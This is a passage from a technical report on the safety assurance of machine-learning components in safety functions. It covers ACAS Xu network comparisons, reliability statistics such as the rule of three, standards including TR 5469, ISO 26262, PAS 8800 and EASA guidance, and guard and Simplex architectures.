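The first small networks were clearly less safe than the table. If every encounter counts equally, they had 1,846 near-collisions against the table's 1,472, a difference that would be significant under McNemar's test however many near-collisions they shared. The final networks had 1,451, only 21 fewer than the table. That difference would be significant only if the networks and the table had different outcomes in fewer than about 115 encounters, which is unlikely for systems that gave alerts at different rates. Julian and colleagues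 had also adjusted the training in response to simulation results, which tends to make the final version look better than it is. The final networks therefore appear to have been about as safe as the table in these simulations, and they reversed their advice slightly more often.

Later researchers found problems that random simulation can miss. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from collisions and worked backwards. For each group of collision states, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until they ran out of possible earlier states or reached two aircraft that were still far apart. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder flying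 straight. Millions of successful simulations had therefore not ruled out failure under ideal conditions, although this does not show that the table would have done better in the same encounters.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks with the lookup tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of situations where the table gave no alert, but in only 57–70% of those where it ordered a turn. Part of this gap may come from a version mismatch, because these tables have a finer grid than the table Julian and colleagues described. The pattern is still a good reason to split results by condition, because most situations need no alert, so a network can agree with the table almost everywhere and still do badly when an aircraft has to turn.

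Boniol and colleagues also produced a much stronger conventional alternative using binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a network of yes-or-no checks on the input that stores each repeated pattern only once. The diagrams shrank each of the five 944-megabyte tables to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes without changing any of the advice. All five would easily fit in the 120 megabytes that Julian and colleagues considered small enough for older aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues had tried other conventional methods, including decision trees, which were less accurate than the neural networks even at 100 megabytes. For a single intruder, the diagrams largely remove the original reason for using neural networks. However, they store only the selected action, and ACAS Xu needs the scores to deal with several intruders at once.

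The tables were also an imperfect standard. Boniol and colleagues tested them against ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the system and proved for some of the networks. At least one table violated four of the ten. A network that copied such a table exactly would violate the same properties.

Another response is to keep the network and correct its errors. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) used simplified versions of the system, where a network gave the right advice for at least 97% of the situations in the table. They stored the correct advice for the remaining situations in a small separate table that the system checks first. The combination is correct at every point on the grid, but this guarantee does not automatically extend to the spaces between points. The approach also requires a complete list of right answers,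 which no one has for camera images.

### Machine learning and logistic regression in medicine

Medicine offers many more comparisons. Doctors use clinical prediction models to estimate a patient's risk of outcomes such as death or disability after a stroke. The traditional method is logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors such as age and blood pressure and converts the total into a probability. The weights come from data, so studies that compare logistic regression with machine learning are comparing simple learned models with complex ones. These studies are still relevant to safety engineers because they show how often extra complexity improves predictions and how easily a weak test can exaggerate the benefit.

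Most of these studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than for a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed studies that had compared logistic regression with machine learning. *COVID-19 Prognostic Models*, a later debate article, reports that the two had the same AUC on average in comparisons with a low risk of bias, but that machine learning did better in those with a high risk of bias. The article suggests that this may be a real advantage of machine learning. A simpler explanation is that poor methods made machine learning look better than it was, because a flexible model can fit the quirks of a small data set and careless testing can make that look like good performance.

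The 2019 review could not compare calibration because too few studies had reported it properly. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. Two models with the same AUC can differ greatly in calibration.

Later reviews mostly support the 2019 conclusion. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) covers models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from having a clot removed. The average AUC was 0.83 for regression models (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine learning models (range 0.65 to 0.98). These averages come from different studies with different patients, so this is not a paired comparison.

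*Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy* (2026) reviews models for a disease in which the spinal cord is compressed in the neck. One machine learning model reached an AUC of 0.93, well above the 0.74–0.77 of a regression model with three factors. But researchers had tested the regression model, and none of the machine learning models, on patients from elsewhere. One of the machine learning models used 1,032 features of medical images, about 12 for each patient who had the outcome. A model with so many features and so few cases can match its training data by chance.

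There are exceptions, particularly with large data sets. *Machine-learning-based prediction models for high-need high-cost patients* (2020) used nationwide medical and insurance records to predict which patients would need the most care. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.824, and gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, had 0.844. Removing the patients' past healthcare costs from the data made a bigger difference than changing the method, lowering the regression model's AUC from 0.824 to 0.708. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, likewise call for the debate to move from the choice of model to the quality of the data.

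These results apply to tasks with a modest number of measured factors, where a simple formula already works well. They are not evidence that logistic regression could find a pedestrian in an image. But for a task such as predicting pump failures from temperature, vibration and age, a developer should try a simple model first and distrust any large advantage for a complex one until it is confirmed on data from another site.

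### How much reliability a test can show

Even a model that clearly beats the alternative may not be reliable enough. In the braking example, the model failed on 40 of 10,000 demands, which suggests a true failure rate between about 0.29% and 0.54%. Even the lower rate would mean about one failure in every 350 demands.

A developer who needs a much lower rate would hope to see no failures at all. But a test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the true probability of failure on each demand is *p*. The chance of getting through one demand without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* independent demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

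(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The rule of three states that if a component handles *n* test demands without a failure, a developer can claim with about 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a test of that length would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. To claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 demands.

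The amount of testing required soon becomes impractical. To show that it meets the SIL 3 limit of one failure in a hundred million demands, a vehicle would need to handle 300 million demands without a failure. At ten demands an hour, that would take about 3,400 years of continuous driving. A fleet of a thousand vehicles would need more than three years, and could not change its software during that time.

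The rule works the same way for learned and conventional software, because it uses only the results of the test. It depends on four conditions:

- The test demands come from the same mix of situations as real use. Thirty thousand successes by day say nothing about the night.
- The demands are independent. A thousand video frames of one pedestrian are not a thousand demands.
- The testers notice every failure. If they overlook half, the true bound is about twice as high.
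- The system does not change. A developer who finds a failure and retrains the model has to start counting again on new demands.

The last condition is especially difficult for learned components, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour on every input. Adelard warns that even reordering the training data can significantly change the result.

### The dispute over quantifying reliability

In 2024, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC stated that no method existed to quantify an AI component's failure probability. They also argued that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. Adelard reached a similar conclusion in 2026, judging it infeasible at present for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software.

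The rule of three is a simple counterexample to the regulators' statement, since it puts an upper bound on the failure probability of any component that can be tested on representative demands. Researchers have also developed methods specifically for machine learning. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes one for classifiers, created by a team led from the University of Liverpool. The method estimates the probability that a classifier will mislabel an input drawn at random from real use.

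The method extends the weighting of day and night results described above. Instead of two conditions, it divides the possible inputs into many small cells, and multiplies the failure rate in each cell by the share of real inputs that fall there. Suppose there are only three cells, which contain 90%, 9% and 1% of real inputs, and the classifier fails on 0.1%, 1% and 20% of the inputs in them. The overall failure probability is:

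(0.90 × 0.001) + (0.09 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 0.20) = 0.0038

The rarest cell accounts for more than half of the total. The full method has four steps, each with its own assumptions.

| Step | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the inputs into cells | Make each cell smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels | The data are good enough to estimate that distance, and all inputs in a cell have the same correct label |
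| Estimate how often real inputs fall in each cell | Fit a smooth distribution to the collected data | The data represent real use |
| Estimate the failure rate in each cell | Run the classifier on random inputs from the cell | Inputs are spread evenly within the cell, and the classifier does better than random guessing everywhere |
| Combine the estimates | Add up the weighted failure rates and calculate an upper bound | The estimates for different cells are independent |

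Images have too many possible cells to examine them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a short list of features, estimate how common different features are, and test only a random sample of cells. This adds a seventh assumption, that the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty. They tried the method on standard image collections, a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs.

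One labelled example can support many tests. If an image shows a stop sign, slightly altered versions of it also show one, so the developer can test thousands of them without labelling each one. But the result depends on assumptions that may be wrong, and the calculated upper bound does not account for this.

One of the demonstrations by Dong and colleagues illustrates the problem. They divided a square containing two classes of points into 62,500 cells and estimated a failure probability of 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490%. Yet the classifier mislabelled 1.8% of the points in an ordinary test. They take the low failure rate within cells as a sign that the classifier is robust. But if the test points came from the same distribution as real use, both figures estimate the same probability and should be close unless the test was very small.

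Empty cells may explain the gap. No one has labelled an example in them, so the method uses the classifier's own most common answer as the correct label. A classifier that is wrong throughout such a cell would therefore appear perfect there. The other demonstrations fit this explanation. With sparse data, the method estimated an error of 0.83% when the test error was 8%. With dense data, which leave fewer cells empty, the estimate of 0.52% was much closer to the test error of 0.79%.

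Another weak point is the assumption that the data represent real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because developers usually collect similar numbers of examples of each class, regardless of how often each class occurs in use. The method also gives a probability per input, which the developer still has to convert into a probability per demand.

The regulators were therefore wrong to say that no method exists, though their caution about relying on one was justified. An assessor could reasonably accept a figure of one failure in 100 for a model that sorts items on a conveyor, where conditions are stable and the operator can check thousands of results. A claim of one failure in a million for a camera on public roads would require far more representative data than developers normally have, and no formula can make up for the shortage. Adelard's narrower claim, that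 learned components cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, is easier to defend for complex tasks. Developers still need to measure failure rates to compare the options.

### Why a confidence score is not a failure probability

Many models attach a confidence score to each output, such as "pedestrian, 99%". Adelard advises against relying on these scores during operation because there is little evidence of how they relate to the probability that the output is correct. A 99% score therefore can't be assumed to mean a 1% chance of failure.

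A typical classifier calculates a number for each of its labels and scales these numbers to add up to 100%. Each score therefore measures the model's support for one label relative to the others. If the training data contained no one lying in the road, the model may label such a person "shadow" with a score of 99%, because nothing in its training made another label more likely.

Developers can check the scores against actual results and adjust them. If 100 of 1,000 outputs scored at 99% turn out to be wrong, developers can correct the scale so that such outputs score 90% instead. But the correction holds only for conditions like those in the check. A scale that is accurate by day may be badly wrong in fog, when a reliable warning would be most useful.

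Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score would not give the probability of failure on demand, because it describes one output and not the whole range of demands. In the worst case, a detector misses a pedestrian completely and produces no score for that person, while its scores for everything else in the image may be high.

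## What standards and regulators accept

Testing alone rarely shows that a component is reliable enough for a demanding safety function, so assessors also check whether developers followed accepted rules. The two most important questions are whether a learned component may perform the safety function and, if the system has a second channel, how much less evidence each channel needs.

Regulations, standards and guidance differ in how binding they are. EU regulations are law, so a manufacturer cannot legally sell a product that breaks them. Standards are binding only when a law, regulator or contract requires them, though following one is often the simplest way to satisfy a regulator. Guidance describes what a regulator expects but usually allows other ways to meet the aim. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC also publish documents that carry less weight than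 full standards. Technical reports (TR) only give information, while technical specifications (TS) set requirements on subjects where practice is still developing.

### Rating a learned component under TR 5469

The most general document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the identical Indian edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). In the report, ISO and IEC acknowledge that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

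An assessor using the report rates each use of AI on two scales. One of them, the usage level, describes how closely the AI is involved in the safety function. The examples in the table are based on a hypothetical factory machine with a laser scanner that can stop the machine when someone comes close.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make the function's decisions automatically | A camera model stops the machine when it detects a person |
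| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make those decisions | A model checks the scanner for a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that may decide automatically | A model generates the logic that stops the machine |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A model helps to develop a display that advises the operator |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A camera model slows the machine early, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
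| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer counts visitors |

The nuclear regulators' turbine model, which could increase the number of reactor trips by cutting maintenance, would be at level C.

The technology class depends on whether known methods can assure the AI's safety. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing safety standards, as they might with a simple linear formula whose parameters engineers chose and checked. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. In Class III, no known methods are adequate. Parts of the same component can fall into different classes. For example, the code library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

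The two ratings together give a recommendation.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing safety standards | Apply their risk-reduction concepts, plus further requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate set of requirements known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing safety standards | Apply existing safety standards | Apply existing safety standards |

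A learned component may therefore perform a safety function, even at level A1, if it is in Class I or II. It must finish learning before it goes into use, because the report allows learning during operation only at level D.

The scheme leaves much to the assessor's judgment. The properties a component needs depend on the application, so the same network might be Class II in a well-lit factory hall and Class III outdoors in fog. The rating is also partly circular, since a developer earns Class II by showing that adequate methods exist, which is usually the point in dispute. The recommendation for Class II is worded the same from level A1 to level C and does not mention SILs. ISO and IEC also suggest using statistical evidence to justify Class III components, although their table has no route for them above level D.

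A good rating also does not show that machine learning was the right choice. IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design ahead of protective devices, but TR 5469 covers only the protective devices. An assessor could rate a camera at A1, Class II, without asking whether a slower, less powerful machine would have made the camera unnecessary.

### Backups, supervision and ensembles

ISO and IEC prefer a system that can tolerate a model's failures to one that relies only on improving the model. TR 5469 describes three architectures for this and states that a developer may need only one or may combine them. The next section explains how they work.

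- A conventional backup takes over when a monitor detects a possible failure. The backup may be a simpler controller, or it may just cut the power. The monitor can itself use AI, but the developer then has to justify its independence from the main model.
- A supervisor keeps the model's output within safe limits. If the limits are too tight, the model ends up behaving like the limiter and no longer brings any benefit.
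- Several models run in parallel, and a voter or other program combines their outputs.

With the first two, much of the safety argument can be based on conventional software. An ensemble does not allow this, so its value depends on whether its models fail on different demands. ISO and IEC suggest making the models more diverse by using different teams, training data, labelling rules, problem formulations, sensors, hardware and kinds of AI. They do not say how much each difference helps.

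Their account of N-version systems is optimistic because it assumes that independently trained models are unlikely to be wrong on the same test cases. Experiments with independently written programs have undermined that assumption. Simulation also can't show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, although they suggest developers can use it for this. If two networks never fail together in 30,000 representative and independent demands, the rule of three supports a joint failure rate of at most about one in 10,000, and only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that would make both fail.

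ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 that will set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from the German standards body DIN, says Part 1 will cover the same uses of AI as TR 5469 and that developers will apply it alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says Part 1 will also consider how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Part 3 will contain worked examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. National bodies can still change a committee draft substantially, so an assessor can use it to anticipate requirements but should not accept a claim of compliance with it.

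### The credit that IEC 61508 gives to redundancy

TR 5469 assigns no numerical credit to any architecture, but IEC 61508 has a rule for systematic faults that applies to components in general. Each component has a systematic capability from SC 1 to SC 4, which reflects how well its developers guarded against such faults and corresponds to the four SILs. If two sufficiently independent components have the same capability, and the safety function fails only when both have a fault, the developer may rate the pair one level higher. Two SC 2 components can therefore support a SIL 3 function, but adding a third does not raise the combination to SC 4.

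The standard credits two SIL 2 channels with at most SIL 3, which is much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would give. If the channels failed independently, both would fail on between one in 10,000 and one in a million demands, which is SIL 4 or better. The standard sets this limit because nobody can establish that two pieces of software are completely independent.

Even this modest rule is hard to apply to a learned component. The developer first has to justify a systematic capability for the component, and most of the methods in IEC 61508 depend on a specification and a design that people can review. Two models trained on the same incomplete data also fail the independence condition.

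### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has its own version of this credit, called automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) decomposition. Developers can split a requirement between two parts and build each to a lower level. The levels run from A to D, where D is the strictest. QM, the level below A, is for parts that need only ordinary quality management.

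| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

The split is allowed only if each part can meet the original safety requirement by itself and the developer shows that the parts are sufficiently independent. To show this, the developer must analyse causes that could affect both parts and failures that could spread from one to the other. The original level still applies to the work of integrating the two parts and to the targets for random hardware failure. Using two copies of the same software normally does not justify a lower level.

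The first condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the driverless vehicle has an ASIL D requirement to brake for people, and the developer assigns ASIL D to the conventional radar channel and QM to the learned camera channel. The camera channel then does not have to meet any ASIL, but the radar channel has to meet the whole requirement alone. If the radar channel tends to miss a child standing beside a parked car, it does not meet the requirement and the split is invalid. Developers often combine cameras and radar because each detects things the other misses. That is a good reason to fit both, but it is also evidence that neither is sufficient alone.

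Splitting the requirement into two ASIL B requirements would not avoid the problem, because the radar would still have to detect the child. The developer would also have to build the learned channel to ASIL B.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI in vehicles

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a software bug or a broken circuit, but a trained model can miss a pedestrian while its code and hardware work as designed. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, covers such "output insufficiencies" as well as systematic faults. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full ISO standard. It applies to AI in safety-related electronic systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds.

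Under PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the AI from those of the vehicle, then select a type of AI and an architecture to meet them. They then build a form of safety case, arguing that no unreasonable risk remains. The specification also covers architectural measures for controlling failures, and discusses the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments together. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

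The specification therefore allows a learned component to take part in a safety function if the developer can support the argument. It also means an assessor should expect the developer to back a redundancy claim with separate evidence of how often both channels miss the same pedestrian when neither has malfunctioned, preferably from running both on the same demands. Splitting ASIL D into B and B reduces the rigour with which developers must build each channel, but does not provide this evidence.

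### Aviation rules in preparation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has not yet completed its detailed rules on AI. Its Concept Paper Issue 2, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2). EASA describes the paper as anticipated guidance that it will turn into rules and acceptable means of compliance. In June 2026 the agency published a proposed Issue 3, which adds systems that operate with little or no human intervention (Level 3). Comments closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026).

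EASA differs from the nuclear regulators on justification. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the useful question is how to introduce AI with evidence proportionate to its effect on safety, rather than simply whether to use it. The agency insists that AI cannot lower safety expectations, and recognises that some applications bring improvements that conventional methods could not. But its suggested questions for applicants do not include whether a conventional design would be enough. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) write in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that aviation is adopting machine learning because some tasks are hard to solve by conventional engineering and others can be done more efficiently with machine learning. Efficiency would be a weak reason in an ALARP argument unless it also made people safer.

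Safety risk mitigation is one of the four building blocks of the guidance framework described in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). Applicants first use their evidence about the model, including how they trained it and how well people can understand it, to decide whether too much risk remains. If so, they add protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup.

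EASA also accepts that an AI tool may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that people can rely on it, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. In its 2026 account, the agency does not offer a similar concession for ensembles.

The proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 and responds to the EU's AI Act with draft specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the framework will at first limit how critical a role AI can play and will exclude continuous learning from safety-related systems. A second proposal will connect the framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial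 Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it was due in 2026, but EASA's account of its AI work that September listed only the first proposal.

The corresponding industry standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), is also late. It will cover how developers build and assure aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing the standard, gave June 2026 as the publication target in their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). That month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in its annual report. Until it is published, applicants can cite it only as a draft.

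The credit for redundancy currently comes from ARP4754, the general industry guideline for developing aircraft systems. If one part's failure could cause a catastrophe, developers must build that part to level A, the strictest. If two independent parts would both have to fail, developers can build both to level B, or one to level A and the other to at least level C. Unlike the D and QM split for cars, both options hold each part to a demanding assurance level. Developers therefore need an accepted way to build a learned component to at least level C before it can qualify for this credit, and ED-324 should help to provide one.

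### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, allows machine learning in safety functions. Manufacturers can assess many kinds of machinery themselves, but they need an independent body to assess a safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same applies to such a system built into a machine. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a model whose weights are fixed after training. A manufacturer who thinks it does not should settle the point with the authorities before relying on self-assessment.

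The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under certain EU laws. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and robustness. The Act lists redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness, but using it does not relax any other requirement. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves the detailed rules to the laws of those sectors.

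In late 2025 the Council of the EU gave 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 as the starting dates for most of the high-risk rules. The European Commission had already proposed postponing these dates, so an assessor should work from the current consolidated text of the Act.

### One person detector in three sectors

Suppose a company trains a model to detect people in camera images and wants to sell it for use in a factory robot, a car and an air taxi. In each case, the company pairs the model with a conventional channel.

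| | Factory robot | Car | Air taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety function | Stop the arm when someone comes close | Brake for someone in the road | Abort the landing when someone is on the pad |
| May the model perform it? | Yes, but the law may require independent assessment | Yes, if the developer can show that no unreasonable risk remains | Guidance covers it with a pilot overseeing; for flight without one, EASA had published only a proposal by mid-2026 |
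| Most that the pair can earn | One level of systematic capability (IEC 61508) | A split such as B and B, or D and QM (ISO 26262) | B and B, or A and C (ARP4754) |
| Force of the rules on AI | Binding law, with a technical report as advice | A voluntary specification, alongside vehicle law | Non-binding guidance and draft rules, alongside aviation law |

The factory case is the easiest to solve. If a laser scanner can stop the arm in time regardless of what the camera does, the company can remove the model from the safety function and use it only to slow the arm early. The model then drops from level A1 to level C under TR 5469, and may no longer legally be a safety component. The company still has to show that the model's errors do not place more demands on the scanner than it can handle.

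The car is harder because there may be no conventional sensor that can meet the whole requirement alone. If so, the company cannot use decomposition to reduce what it must prove about the model, however different the two channels are. The air taxi's pilot affects which guidance applies but may not provide much protection. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and a pilot who has two seconds to notice a missed warning can do little about it.

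## Pairing a learned component with conventional software

A second channel reduces risk only if it does something useful when the model is wrong, and conventional software may not be able to. Adelard points out that developers should use a model only where conventional software cannot determine the correct output, but in those cases conventional software also cannot take over the model's job or reliably tell when the model is wrong. Adelard therefore expects that a person will usually have to take over when a model fails, which is too slow for a braking system.

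This reasoning applies only to a backup that does the same job as the model. Designers can avoid the dilemma in three ways, each of which gives the conventional software an easier job.

### Easier jobs for the backup

Conventional software can sometimes check an answer that it could not have found itself. Suppose a model plans how a robot arm should carry a container through a crowded glove box. Finding a smooth path is hard, but a conventional program can calculate the arm's position at every step and reject any path that touches a wall. Adelard suggests a similar check in which the operator first tries out a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a simulation of the real plant. The simulation must match the plant for the check to be reliable. If someone has moved a shelf since the last survey, the program could approve a path that hits it. This approach also does little for perception,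 because checking that an image contains no people is as hard as finding them.

The backup can instead perform a cruder function that is safe but less useful. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a vehicle can avoid obstacles if it knows only which space they occupy, although it would need to identify them to predict where they will go. Avoiding obstacles this way is a problem in geometry and doesn't require object recognition, the part of the task that no one can specify. The vehicle also needs a safe response that doesn't depend on knowing what the objects are, such as stopping, which a car can usually do but an aircraft in flight cannot.

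Finally, a conventional channel can be designed to cover only the worst cases. For example, a radar program might brake only for large, close objects. It would not earn the ISO 26262 credit described earlier, because it cannot meet the whole requirement alone, but it would prevent some of the most serious collisions. The model would have no backup on the remaining demands, so those have to be counted separately in the safety case.

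### Limits on the model's output

The simplest way to combine the two is to limit what the model can command, as in the earlier temperature-setting example. Conventional code replaces any output outside the safe range with the nearest permitted value, and the system keeps running.

Limits work badly when the safe output depends on the situation. A fixed limit has to be safe in the worst situation, which may make it too tight for the others. A limit that varies with the situation depends on sensors, which can also be wrong. A braking system must usually be allowed not to brake, so no fixed limit can catch a failure to detect a pedestrian.

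A series of outputs can also cause harm even if each one is safe on its own. Adelard warns that a learned component's output may oscillate when its input is almost constant. A valve that swings between two permitted positions every second could wear out or send pressure waves through a pipe. Engineers may therefore need to limit how fast the output changes as well as how large it is.

### A guard that can veto

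A guard with a veto compares each output with its own evidence and substitutes a safe action if the two conflict. Bansal and colleagues built one for a driving system that uses neural networks to detect objects. They chose object detection after reviewing four fatal collisions with published investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect the obstacle, and in the fourth it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

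Their guard uses lidar, which measures distance with laser beams. A conventional algorithm separates laser returns that come from the ground from those that come from obstacles. Whenever either list of obstacles changes, the guard goes through the following steps for each obstacle that the algorithm has found:

1. Check whether the neural network has also detected it. If so, do nothing.
2. If not, check whether the vehicle and the obstacle could collide within the time the vehicle needs to stop.
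3. If they could, apply the brakes.

Because the algorithm is geometric, Bansal and colleagues could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm's core step to detect it at each distance, and from that a safe speed. In their simulation, the guard was guaranteed to stop the vehicle for a stationary obstacle 0.75 metres high at speeds of up to 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h). The vehicle needs about 21 metres to stop from that speed.

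The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public driving dataset. In an automatic comparison, it appeared to miss 163 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. After inspecting these by hand, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had detected but split into pieces, which left no misses. If the 7,565 cases were independent, the rule of three would put the miss rate below about one in 2,500, but many were the same objects in successive frames, so the evidence is weaker than that.

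Bansal and colleagues also ran about 2,400 simulations in which a vehicle approached a stationary car. In some runs, they deleted the car from the neural network's output. At speeds below the calculated limit, the guard did as well as a system that braked as hard as possible from the start. Above the limit, it had more collisions. These runs show that the guard responds correctly when the network misses an ordinary car, but not that it detects the kinds of obstacle that networks tend to miss.

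The guard is also designed not to intervene once the network has detected an obstacle, even if the vehicle is about to hit it. It therefore offers no protection against a bad plan. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer on the road, where hitting the animal may be safer than swerving or braking into other traffic. The guard cannot make that judgement, so the driving software decides.

### How much risk a guard removes

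Suppose a model produces a dangerous output on 1% of demands, and a guard misses 5% of those outputs. The remaining failure probability is:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

The 5% has to be the guard's miss rate on the demands that the model gets wrong, which may be very different from its miss rate overall. Suppose the developer tests both on 10,000 obstacles. The model misses 100 of them and the guard misses 500, or 5%. If the guard's misses are spread evenly, about five will fall among the 100 that the model missed. But small, dark or half-hidden obstacles may be hard for both. If the guard misses 30 of those 100, the remaining failure probability is:

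0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000

That is six times as high, although neither component has become less reliable. The guard is still worth having because it removes 70% of the model's failures, but it would be wrong to claim a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 in the safety case.

By the rule of three, a developer who wants 95% confidence that the guard misses no more than 5% of the model's failures needs about 60 such failures, and the guard must catch them all. If the model fails on 1% of demands, collecting 60 failures takes about 6,000 demands. Simulating failures by deleting objects from the model's output is much faster, but it tests the guard on easy obstacles that the model had already detected.

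### The Simplex architecture

A guard that checks one output at a time may act too late. If a vehicle enters an icy bend too fast, there may soon be no steering command that can keep it on the road. The Simplex architecture addresses this by pairing an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, with a simpler one that engineers can verify. A monitor selects which one is in control and switches to the simpler one while recovery is still possible.

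Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a version for a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a rod balanced upright at its end. The system works as follows:

1. Engineers design the simple controller with standard control theory.
2. They estimate the recoverable region, which contains the states from which the simple controller can bring the rod back upright. A state consists of two angles and the two speeds at which they are changing. No formula gives the exact region, so the engineers fit an ellipsoid that should lie inside it.
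3. The neural network controls the motor while the state stays inside the ellipsoid. The monitor checks this every 2 milliseconds by calculating an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge.
4. If the index reaches 1, the monitor gives control to the simple controller.
5. The network gets control back only when the index falls below 0.1. Without this gap, the two controllers might keep switching back and forth.

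The index is **x**ᵀ*P***x**, where **x** is the list of four measurements and *P* is a matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The monitor needs no information about the network, because the ellipsoid depends only on the pendulum and the simple controller.

When someone pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which restored the balance, and the network then took over again. This demonstrates the mechanism but does not give a failure rate. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that balancing a pendulum does not require a neural network.

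The experiment also shows several ways Simplex can fail. One bad command could push the rod from inside the ellipsoid to a state beyond recovery before the next check. To guarantee stability, the monitor should predict the next state and switch if that state would be outside the ellipsoid. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time. They never saw the problem in their experiments, probably because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region.

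The region could also be wrong, because engineers calculate it from a mathematical model of the pendulum. The researchers simulated recovery from many points on the region's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the simple controller recovered from all of them. They note that such sampling is not a guarantee.

The network ran under Linux, which does not guarantee when a calculation will finish, so the monitor also switched controllers if the network's output was late. In 10,000 samples, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The researchers isolated the network from the safety software and gave it no direct access to the motor, but the two programs ran on the same chip, so a fault in the chip could stop both.

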